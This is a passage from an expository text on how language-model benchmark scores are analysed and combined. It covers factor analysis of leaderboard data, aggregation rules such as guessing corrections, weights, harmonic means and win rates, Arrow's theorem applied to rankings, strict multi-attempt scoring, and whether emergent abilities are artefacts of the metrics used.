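Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied newer models using a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Twelve benchmarks had enough data, including HLE and four that imitate paid work, such as banking tasks. Only 96 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) had scores on all twelve.

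The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance and was correlated with release date ($R^2$ = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so it is unclear how much of the factor's dominance comes from comparing older models with newer ones.

A large first factor is partly a restatement of the average correlation. If $k$ benchmarks all correlate at $r$, their first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounts for

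$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of the total variance. The twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, for which the formula gives 81%. Zhu observed 79.4%. Someone who already knows that the benchmarks are strongly correlated learns little more from hearing that one component dominates.

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a benchmark better than a single average does. For each of the four work benchmarks, Zhu predicted the scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in held-out scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and it remained with two, four or five factors.

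However, the factors' advantage over the average appeared only with linear prediction methods. With two methods based on decision trees, the average did better. Zhu gives more weight to the linear results because those methods predicted more accurately, which is reasonable with only 96 configurations. The test suggests an average discards some useful information. It does not show that the work benchmarks measure something distinct, since the eleven predictors included the other three work benchmarks and the factors also improved predictions for most of the academic benchmarks.

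### Why studies find one factor, three or eight

Most rules for deciding how many factors to keep use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each factor accounts for, in units of one task's variance. With twelve tasks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should account for more variance than a single task does. Parallel analysis generates random scores for the same number of models and tasks, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would usually produce.

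Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random benchmark of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below both its benchmark of 1.57 and 1, so both rules gave one factor. The Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, favoured four factors on the same data. The 74.5% figure comes from a three-factor solution, which none of these rules supported. Zhu needed more than one factor to compute it, because a single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition.

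Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks. They combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors together account for 85% of the variance, which gave them eight factors. These include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They say that eight is not the only correct number. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) settled on three factors because the results stayed stable and easy to interpret when the researchers split the data at random.

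| Study | Models | Tasks or benchmarks | Rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Bayesian information criterion | 4 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

The rule is only one reason for the disagreement. Kearns describes an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues that also used parallel analysis and found three factors in the results of 29 models. More models make it easier to detect a small factor. For random scores on twelve tasks, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.8 with 96 models but only about 1.1 with 4,395. Zhu's second eigenvalue, 0.91, would have been too small even with thousands of models. A wider range of tasks also gives more factors a chance to appear.

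The choice of scale also matters, but its effect differs between datasets. The logit scale reduced the first factor's share from 72% to 41% in Kearns' data but raised it from 74.5% to 91.8% in Zhu's. Whether a study finds that AI has one, three or eight abilities therefore depends on the models, the tasks, the scale and the rule used to count abilities.

### From correlated scores to one capability

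Scores can move together even when no general ability exists, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. If each task uses a random 60% of a thousand small, unrelated skills, any two tasks share about 360 of the 600 skills that each requires, and their scores correlate at about 0.6. With twelve such tasks, the first principal component would account for about 63% of the total variance.

Mixing old and new models has a similar effect. Suppose mathematics and translation have nothing in common, but both improve each year, and release date accounts for 60% of the variance in each. Their scores will correlate at 0.6 across all models and at zero among models released on the same day.

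Krakauer tried to remove this effect from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Subtracting the trend lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. The sample is very small, but together with Zhu's result, these figures suggest that release date only partly explains the correlation. Models released at the same time still differ in size and training budget, which could make some of them better at everything.

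Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic, though Krakauer takes it as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had masked. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a factor, subtracting it leaves each model with remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark means lower ones elsewhere. The correlations then have to average about −0.25 whatever abilities the models have. The arithmetic doesn't explain why two benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science still correlated at +0.59, but 19 models are too few to be confident about that result.

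Training data may also contribute to the correlations. A company that gathers more text will usually get more mathematics, history and computer code together, and its models may then improve on all three for separate reasons. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but identical data alone would not produce the correlations, because factor analysis uses only differences between models. Companies also prepare their models for several well-known benchmarks at once. Krakauer notes that human intelligence tests have no equivalent of this feedback from benchmarks to model development.

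The Open LLM Leaderboard also includes many modified copies of the same models. If one popular original is good at both logic and sarcasm, hundreds of copies will share that coincidence, and counting them as independent evidence will exaggerate the link between the two skills. But removing related models does not always weaken the general factor. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Different effort settings of the same model may have created some of the secondary variation, since longer reasoning probably helps more with mathematics than with recalling facts.

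Finally, tasks may be alike because like-minded people wrote them. Suppose volunteers submit ten arithmetic tasks that correlate at 0.8 with one another, along with ten tasks that don't correlate with any other task. Arithmetic will be the largest component, with 41% of the total variance. If they had submitted only two arithmetic tasks with the same ten others, its share would have been 15%, even though the models were the same. In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, questions from the same benchmark tended to load on the same factor, and the "misconception resistance" factor rests mainly on TruthfulQA. Such a factor could reflect an ability to resist misconceptions, or the style in which one group of authors wrote its questions.

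A general factor in BIG-bench scores is therefore good evidence that some models are better than others on most of the tasks this crowd wrote, but weak evidence that a single capability explains the difference. A more direct test would be to train a model on one group of tasks and check whether it improves on the others more than a copy given the same amount of unrelated training.

### Prediction without an explanation

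For routine work, such as checking dozens of intermediate versions of a model during training, an engineer with a limited budget can reasonably run only five benchmarks if they predict the other 128 well enough. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the correlations come from a general ability, from release dates or from shared data.

But the cause matters when training methods change, because a relationship that held among earlier models may fail for later ones, and nobody can see this from the short test alone. Ye and colleagues tested whether their network could predict the largest PaLM model's results from those of smaller PaLM models and other model families. It explained only 15% of the variance, compared with 70% for the largest GPT-3 model. Sudden jumps on individual tasks make such predictions harder.

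The cause of the correlations also matters once companies know which tasks evaluators use. If all 133 benchmarks reflected one ability, a company that trained hard for the chosen five would improve on the rest too. If the correlations exist only because companies have so far improved everything at once, the five scores could rise while the others did not. Evaluators who rely on a short test should occasionally run a random sample of the omitted tasks and compare the results with the predictions.

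### What breadth buys

Ranking models of very different ability takes few tasks. At the average correlation that Kearns found, 0.64, the reliability formula gives eight tasks a combined reliability of 0.93, so most of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench are redundant for a rough ordering of models. Ranking close rivals takes many more tasks, as we saw earlier.

An employer may want to know where a model is unexpectedly weak, which a profile can show but an average hides. Maimon and colleagues compared two models with nearly identical ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The models had clearly different strengths on the eight factors.

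Even eight factors can miss a weakness confined to one kind of task. If a model has unusual weaknesses on 10 of 200 tasks, a random selection of eight tasks has about a 66% chance of including none of those 10. Choosing the eight tasks that best predict performance on the others may raise that chance, because an isolated weakness tends to show up on tasks that resemble no others.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, give an example of what a general factor can leave out. They found such a factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes it could have ruled out. In a hard version, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it received the boxes as an image, and 0.99 when it also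 received a text description that added no information about the boxes. Scores on the new tests correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, but no one would have predicted this gap from a high general score.

Finding such gaps takes a wide range of tasks, with enough items in each to distinguish a real weakness from bad luck. Suppose a model's other results suggest that it should get 70% on a task, but it gets 50%. With 250 items, the margin of error on its score is about ±6 points, so chance in the choice of items is an unlikely explanation. With 20 items, the margin is about ±22 points, and chance could easily explain the result. The tasks must also differ in kind, so twenty variations on arithmetic would not help, however many items they had. A crowd is most useful when its members submit tasks that nobody else would have, including tasks whose scores are useless for predicting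 anything else.

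## How many task scores become one number

To give a model one score for a whole battery, organisers put its task scores on a common scale, adjust them for lucky guesses, weight the tasks and combine the scores. Each step has several reasonable methods, and the choice of method can change which model ranks first, even when the models' answers stay the same.

### A common scale and a correction for guessing

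Some scores have no natural maximum. Researchers who train programs to play Atari games often divide each program's score by a human player's. But in a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score orders of magnitude more than people do. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that these games dominate the mean. Many researchers now report the median instead, which sometimes ranks the programs differently.

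Percentages share a scale but not a starting point, because guessing earns more on some tasks than on others. The usual correction is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{\text{maximum}-\text{chance}}$$

so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 1. It matters a good deal on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, whose 23 tasks are harder replacements for those in BIG-Bench Hard. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, report that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 52% on a task about causes and 48% on arithmetic with dates and times. Random guessing would score 38% on causes and 0.5% on dates. The corrected scores are 23% and 48%, so the task that looked like the model's better one was much the worse.

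The formula assumes that a model either works out the answer or picks at random. But a model that can rule out two of five options will beat chance without working out the answer. Models can also score below chance. On a set of logic puzzles where guessing would earn 15.4%, DeepSeek R1 scored 8%, which the formula turns into −9%. Kazemi and colleagues found that most scores below chance came from models that ran out of output length before they reached an answer. The formula also assumes that a perfect model would get the maximum score, which it can't do if some of the official answers are wrong.

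Correcting for guessing also changes how much each task counts. On a yes-or-no task, where chance is 50%, the correction doubles every difference between models, including differences due to luck. Suppose one model gets 60% on a yes-or-no task and 52% on a task where chance is 0%, while another gets 70% and 40%. The first has the higher raw average, 56% to 55%, but after the correction the second leads by 40% to 36%.

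### Who sets the weights

BIG-bench's overall score is an average that weights every task equally, so a subject's weight depends on how many tasks contributors submitted on it. If three chess players had each submitted ten of the 204 tasks, chess would make up almost 15% of the average, even if nobody thought it was that important. HLE weights every question equally, so the subjects with the most questions count the most.

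Organisers can limit this by averaging scores within each subject and then across subjects. Dehghani and colleagues mention this remedy for VTAB, a battery of image tasks, two of which (counting objects and judging distances) use the same pictures. The weights then depend on how the organisers divide the tasks into subjects. Chess and card games together get twice as much weight if they count as two subjects instead of one.

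A task's influence on the ranking also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If all models score between 88% and 92% on a task weighted 15%, that task can separate them by at most 0.6 points in the final average. A task weighted only 5% can separate them by 3 points if their scores range from 20% to 80%.

### Three kinds of mean

Model A scores 90 on one task and 10 on another. Model B scores 45 on both.

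| Mean | Calculation for A | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (90 + 10) / 2 | 50 | 45 |
| Geometric | √(90 × 10) | 30 | 45 |
| Harmonic | 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) | 18 | 45 |

A scores higher than B on the arithmetic mean but much lower on the other two, which penalise uneven scores. The right mean depends on how someone will use the model. If a user has 100 jobs, half of each kind, and keeps whatever the model gets right, A will complete 50 of them and B 45, as the arithmetic mean predicts.

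If every job requires both skills, and success at one is independent of success at the other, A will complete 9% of the jobs (0.9 × 0.1) and B about 20%. The geometric mean ranks the models in the same order. The harmonic mean suits a user who needs one success at each task and can retry until they get it. A will need 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 11.1 attempts on average, and B will need 4.4. A's two successes in 11.1 attempts give a rate of 18%, which is the harmonic mean of its scores.

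Most batteries use the arithmetic mean of their task scores, so a gain on one task offsets an equal loss on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) treats this as an unstated utilitarian assumption and offers eight voting procedures as alternatives.

### The two averages of BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for their headline score. They argue that a model can have a misleadingly high arithmetic average if it excels at a few tasks and fails at others, and that general reasoning should be consistent. They also report the percentage of all questions a model answers correctly, which they call the micro average. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best general-purpose model they tested, got 9.8% by harmonic mean and 23.9% by micro average. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, got 44.8% and 54.2%.

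The choice also reverses the order of two models. The published scores for each task allow several other comparisons:

| Way of combining the 23 tasks | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 23.9 | 34.9 |
| Average over tasks | 24.4 | 35.2 |
| Median task | 18.5 | 29.5 |
| Tasks on which it beats the other (one tie) | 6 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean, as published | 9.8 | 6.8 |

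DeepSeek R1 loses on the harmonic mean because it got every question wrong in two tasks, finding meeting times in several calendars and keeping track of a large collection of objects. The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/score, which is impossible when a score is zero, so Kazemi and colleagues add 1 to every score first. Those two tasks, out of 23, then make up 59% of DeepSeek R1's sum.

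The added 1 is arbitrary, and it affects the outcome. Adding 5 instead would produce a near tie, and adding 10 would put DeepSeek R1 ahead, 27.2 to 25.4. The harmonic mean is also very sensitive to luck on the hardest tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered one of the 200 calendar questions correctly. A second correct answer would have raised its headline score from 9.8% to 10.5%, but its micro average, which is taken over all 4,520 questions, by only 0.02 points. Kazemi and colleagues seem to have recognised the problem, since they use the micro average for a shorter version of the battery with only 20 questions per task.

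Rewarding consistency is reasonable, but a measure that depends mostly on the tasks where models score near zero is a noisy way to do it, particularly if some of those zeros come from answers the model never finished. Reporting the average of each model's five worst tasks beside the overall average would show unevenness with much less noise.

### When a new model changes the order of the others

Some leaderboards avoid combining scores from different scales by using only the order of the models on each task. One such measure is the win rate, which is the share of comparisons a model wins when it is compared with every other model on each task. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, has ranked models this way.

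A model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) illustrates this by comparing three models, here called X, Y and Z, on nine tasks and then adding a fourth, W.

| Number of tasks | Order, best first | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
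| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first X and Y tie, with 10 wins each in 18 comparisons. W is then added and loses to Y on all nine tasks but to X on only six, so Y now has 19 wins in 27 comparisons and X has 16. Y takes the lead even though the order of X and Y on each task is unchanged, and X still beats Y on six of the nine.

Counting only head-to-head majorities would remove the influence of W, but it can fail to produce a ranking. In this example, X beats Y by six tasks to three, Y beats Z by seven to two, and Z beats X by five to four.

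The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system avoids every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to batteries, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. Suppose a rule uses only the order of the models on each task and must work for every possible pattern of orders, with at least three tasks and three models. It cannot then satisfy all of these conditions:

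- No single task dictates the final ranking.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models does not depend on which other models are on the list.

The theorem covers every possible pattern of rankings, but real results may be more regular. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for a pattern called single-peakedness, in which the models can be lined up so that each ranking has a single best point and gets steadily worse on either side of it. When this pattern holds, majority comparisons never form a cycle. The paper treats measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters, and MMLU's 57 subjects as separate elections. The pattern held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested.

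In other cases, adding a model reversed the order of two others. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models by its average position on accuracy, speed and brevity, and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and dropped Claude to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

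### Average scores have a weakness of their own

Adding a new model cannot change the other models' average scores, but a seemingly harmless change to a task can. Suppose half the answer keys in model A's strong task become wrong. A's score there falls from 90 to 45 and B's from 45 to 22.5, which in effect halves the task's weight in the overall average. A still scores twice as high as B on that task, but B now leads on the overall average, 33.8 to 27.5.

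Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes could disturb the rankings of seven batteries that average scores, including BIG-Bench Hard, and how much adding or removing models could disturb the rankings of eleven that use win rates. The more the order of the models differed from task to task, the easier the overall ranking was to disturb. This is partly arithmetic, because if every task ranks the models identically, changing the weights cannot alter the order. Zhang and Hardt also searched for the most disruptive changes, so their results describe a bad case rather than a typical one. The finding is still a problem for crowdsourced batteries, whose main attraction is the variety of their tasks.

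One advantage of win rates is that they are harder to rig than the arithmetic mean. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard a developer would have to train on to put a given model first among 4,507. The median was 22 tasks with win rates and 13 with the mean. This is probably because memorising the answers to a task where every other model scores 20% can add 80 points to a model's score on that task. All 80 points count towards the mean, while a win rate only reflects how many models it beats. The calculation assumes that training on a task improves the model on that task alone.

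### How the winner depends on the tasks

Adding or removing tasks can change the winner under any of these rules. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a battery for language understanding, and averaged them over every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and nearly 60 different rankings of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, and reversals are most likely between models that perform similarly.

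Rankings are more stable when the models differ more. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight models on building interactive data dashboards. Win rates and two statistical models of the pairwise results all gave the same order. Rankings from random sets of 25 of its 120 tasks had an average correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, and rankings from sets of 100 averaged 0.945. The same model ranked first in all 300 sets of 100 tasks, but any two of these sets share at least 80 tasks, so some of that agreement is expected.

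*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found that neighbouring models in HELM's ranking often swapped places even when all the questions were included. It concluded that talking about HELM's top model is pointless, although the rest of the ranking was fairly reliable. A leaderboard could reflect this by grouping tied models instead of ranking each one separately.

### Combining several attempts

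Organisers who run each question more than once also have to combine the attempts. Suppose model C always answers the same three quarters of the questions correctly and fails the rest, while model D has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Both average 75%. If one success in four attempts is enough, C scores 75% and D scores 99.6%. If all four attempts must succeed, C still scores 75% but D scores only 32%.

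*Humanity's First Exam*, the test of elementary skills from November 2026, uses the strict rule. A model earns credit for a family of four related prompts only if it answers all four correctly on all four attempts, sixteen correct answers in total. This is why the top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on families, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. If each of the sixteen answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of families would pass, so the models' mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families.

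Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the lenient rule, which gave models several chances, scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, too narrow a range to separate the models clearly. Under the strict rule, they ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The lenient score may matter more to a user who can check the answers and try again, but someone who runs a model unsupervised needs the strict one. All-or-nothing rules can also make steady improvement look sudden.

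Each family began with a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the 85.8% does not describe simple questions in general. The figure also depends on the mix of tasks. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the 136 families include an image. Results on the other 57 are more relevant to someone who works only with text.

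### An index with explicit weights

A company that tests AI models can choose its weights openly instead of leaving them to a crowd. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the formula for version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four categories. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25%.

| Test | Category | Questions or tasks | Weight | Index points per extra one solved |
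|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 91 | 15% | Depends on rivals |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| CritPt (hard subset) | Science | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
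| AA-Omniscience | General | 3,000 | 15% | 0.003 for accuracy |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

The last column comes from dividing each weight by the number of questions. One CritPt problem counts as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond, a selection of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. If every question counted equally, AA-Omniscience alone would make up 58% of the index. The chosen weights prevent that, but they also make the index more sensitive to which questions a small test happens to include. For a model that solves about half of CritPt's 40 problems, the choice of problems could shift its CritPt score by about 15 points either way, which would shift the whole index by 1.5 points.

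AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, uses Elo ratings. These depend on how often a model beats the others in direct comparisons, so a model's score could change when the set of competitors changes. Elo points are also not percentages, so someone has to decide how many of them equal a percentage point on the other tests. That decision affects the ranking as much as the stated weight does.

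The tests themselves include several judgments about what counts as success. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a safety rule while doing it, and GDP.pdf requires an answer to meet every criterion. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight is for not making up answers. People who disagree with these choices, or with giving coding as much weight as science, can recalculate the index with their own weights.

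### One number or a profile

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not suit every use, but considers it the most useful single measure for comparing language models. There is a good case for having such a measure, because a buyer has to pick one model and few buyers have time to study nine results, let alone 204. When models differ widely, most tasks rank them in the same order, so averaging the scores loses little information.

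A formula published in advance also makes it harder for companies to advertise only their best results. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, for example, o3-mini was far ahead at scheduling meetings, DeepSeek R1 at deductions in an imaginary board game, and GPT-4o at choosing the funniest caption for a cartoon. Without an agreed total, each company could have claimed first place by citing only the tasks its models led.

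The case for reporting a profile of separate scores is that people use models for different things. Dehghani and colleagues object that averaging favours well-rounded models over specialists, even though some users may need a specialist. An average can also hide one hazardous skill among many harmless ones.

A profile of separate task scores can also mislead, because some differences will arise by chance. If someone compares two equally good models on 204 tasks and tests each difference at the usual 5% level, about ten will appear "significant". Scores for perhaps eight or ten groups of tasks, each with its margin of error, are more trustworthy than 204 separate scores, although someone again has to choose the groups.

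Evaluators can also report how far a ranking depends on the weights. Model A, with scores of 90 and 10, beats model B, with 45 and 45, whenever the first task has more than about 44% of the weight. Readers who know this threshold can choose between the models based on their own view of how much each task matters. With many tasks, evaluators can use a computer to try thousands of sets of weights and report how often each model wins. A model that wins with nearly all of them has a strong claim to first place, but if it wins with only 55% of them, its position depends largely on who chose the weights.

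## What sudden jumps on individual tasks show about emergence

A battery's average score usually rises smoothly as models grow, but scores on some individual tasks stay near the level of guessing through several model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers call this emergence. It worries people who forecast AI progress, because they could not have predicted the rise from the smaller models' scores.

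*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper concludes that extrapolating from smaller models' results is not enough to predict such an ability.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" draws much of its evidence from BIG-bench, which supplied four of the eight examples in the paper's main figure. On one, a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero as training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) increased by several orders of magnitude. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. The other three tasks were reading phonetic symbols, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

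Two of the researchers also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves:

| How scores change with model size | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rise smoothly | 58 | Counting objects |
| Stay near chance, then rise well above it | 67 | Spotting sarcasm |
| Never beat chance | 45 | Working out who is lying |
| Other, such as too noisy to classify | 40 | Spelling bee |

Wei later compiled a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Of its entries, 67 come from BIG-bench and 51 are MMLU subjects, so these two test collections account for 86% of the list.

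The list also gives the model in which each ability first appeared. For 48 of the 67 BIG-bench tasks, this was the largest model in its family: PaLM with 540 billion parameters (25 tasks), GPT-3 with 175 billion (15) or LaMDA with 137 billion (8). The next-largest PaLM model was almost nine times smaller, and the next-largest GPT-3 model was 13 times smaller. With gaps that wide, a high score from the largest model could reflect either a sudden jump or steady improvement across intermediate sizes that nobody trained.

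The size at which an ability appears also varies from one family of models to another. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because of better training data. One team found that training models to follow instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another soon made it work at 11 billion with a different model design.

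### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who call an ability emergent may be making any of three claims:

- The score jumped from one model size to the next.
- The ability itself jumped, so that the larger model can do something the smaller one was nowhere near doing.
- Nobody could have predicted the jump from the smaller models.

A task score can jump even when the underlying ability improves gradually. A student whose marks rise steadily from 45 to 55 goes from failing to passing if the pass mark is 50, but has not suddenly learned the subject. An ability can also change abruptly in a predictable way, just as water freezes abruptly at a known temperature.

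### Measuring the shape of a curve

BIG-bench's organisers devised two measures for these curves. Ye and colleagues describe linearity as the extent to which performance improves reliably with size, and breakthroughness as the extent to which models learn a task only beyond some critical size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), use a BIG-bench formula that captures the second idea. If $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the scores of $N$ models from smallest to largest, the emergence score is

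$$\pm\frac{\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score does. The numerator is the total change, and the denominator is the size of a typical step. Scores of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 give 40 / 10 = 4. Scores of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 45 cover the same range, but the typical step is only 1, so the result is 40.

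The formula can also give a high value to a trivial change. Scores of 5, 5, 5.1, 5.1 and 7 produce a value of about 28, because the typical step is almost zero. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value only as a hint of emergence and check it against the hand-sorted tasks.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

They mainly argue that the scoring rule can create a jump. A language model writes one token at a time, and under exact string match it gets credit only if every token of the answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

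| Chance of getting each token right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero until the model gets most tokens right, then climbs fast.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues start from cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct one. This loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If it equals $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative, the chance of getting all $k$ tokens right is

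$$\left[e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right]^{k}$$

A longer answer makes the curve stay near zero for longer. The researchers acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones.

Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each token of a ten-token answer right 60% of the time should produce about six exact matches in 1,000 attempts. On a 100-item test, it has a 55% chance of producing none, and a score of zero would look like a complete lack of ability.

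Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 gets no credit, and one that gives it 0.51 gets full credit. But the average score on a task will jump only if this probability passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size. Otherwise, the average will rise gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy rose suddenly with model size. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test items, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. The researchers also produced jumps in image-classification networks by giving credit only when a network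 classified several images in a row correctly.

These experiments show convincingly that changing the metric can turn a sharp curve into a gentle one. They are weaker evidence that performance improved steadily throughout, since only four GPT-3 models were available and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergence as disputed.

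### The survey of BIG-bench's metrics

If the metric creates the jumps, they should appear mostly under metrics that give no credit for near misses. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities in BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence.

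The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other tasks use the same two metrics. If 90% of them did, 92% would not be surprising. The share is probably high, because when Ye and colleagues explain how they put BIG-bench scores on a common scale, they mention only these two metrics and ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference text. Many of the 39 metrics, including several measures of gender bias, are also specialised and may apply to only one or two tasks each.

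The survey shows only that the remaining 8% appeared under other metrics, some of which can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) misreads them as breakthroughs that persist under better metrics.

A more direct check is to rescore the same outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped. When they used the Brier score instead, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

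A model can improve its Brier score without getting better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in an option chosen at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75, even though it is no more accurate. Part of the smooth improvement under the Brier score could therefore come from small models becoming less overconfident.

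### When only complete success counts

Even if a model's per-token accuracy improves steadily, a jump in its exact-match score can be a real change in its usefulness, because some uses require the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program with one broken line may not run.

Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives several reasons why emergence is notable, including that people can't easily predict it from smaller models' curves and that developers never specified the abilities, since they only trained the model to predict the next word. Neither of these reasons requires the underlying ability to change abruptly.

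A smooth metric is still valuable if it helps a developer predict when exact success will become common. A developer whose model gets each token right 80% of the time, and who expects 95% from the next model, can forecast that exact match on ten-token answers will rise from 11% to 60%. The forecast will be poor if the errors are far from independent or if the smooth metric measures something other than the skill in question.

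### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

In 2022, Wei and colleagues examined whether the choice of metric explains sudden jumps, using six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. On all six, cross-entropy loss was already improving among the smaller models while their scores were still at chance. This supports the idea that the usual scores miss progress.

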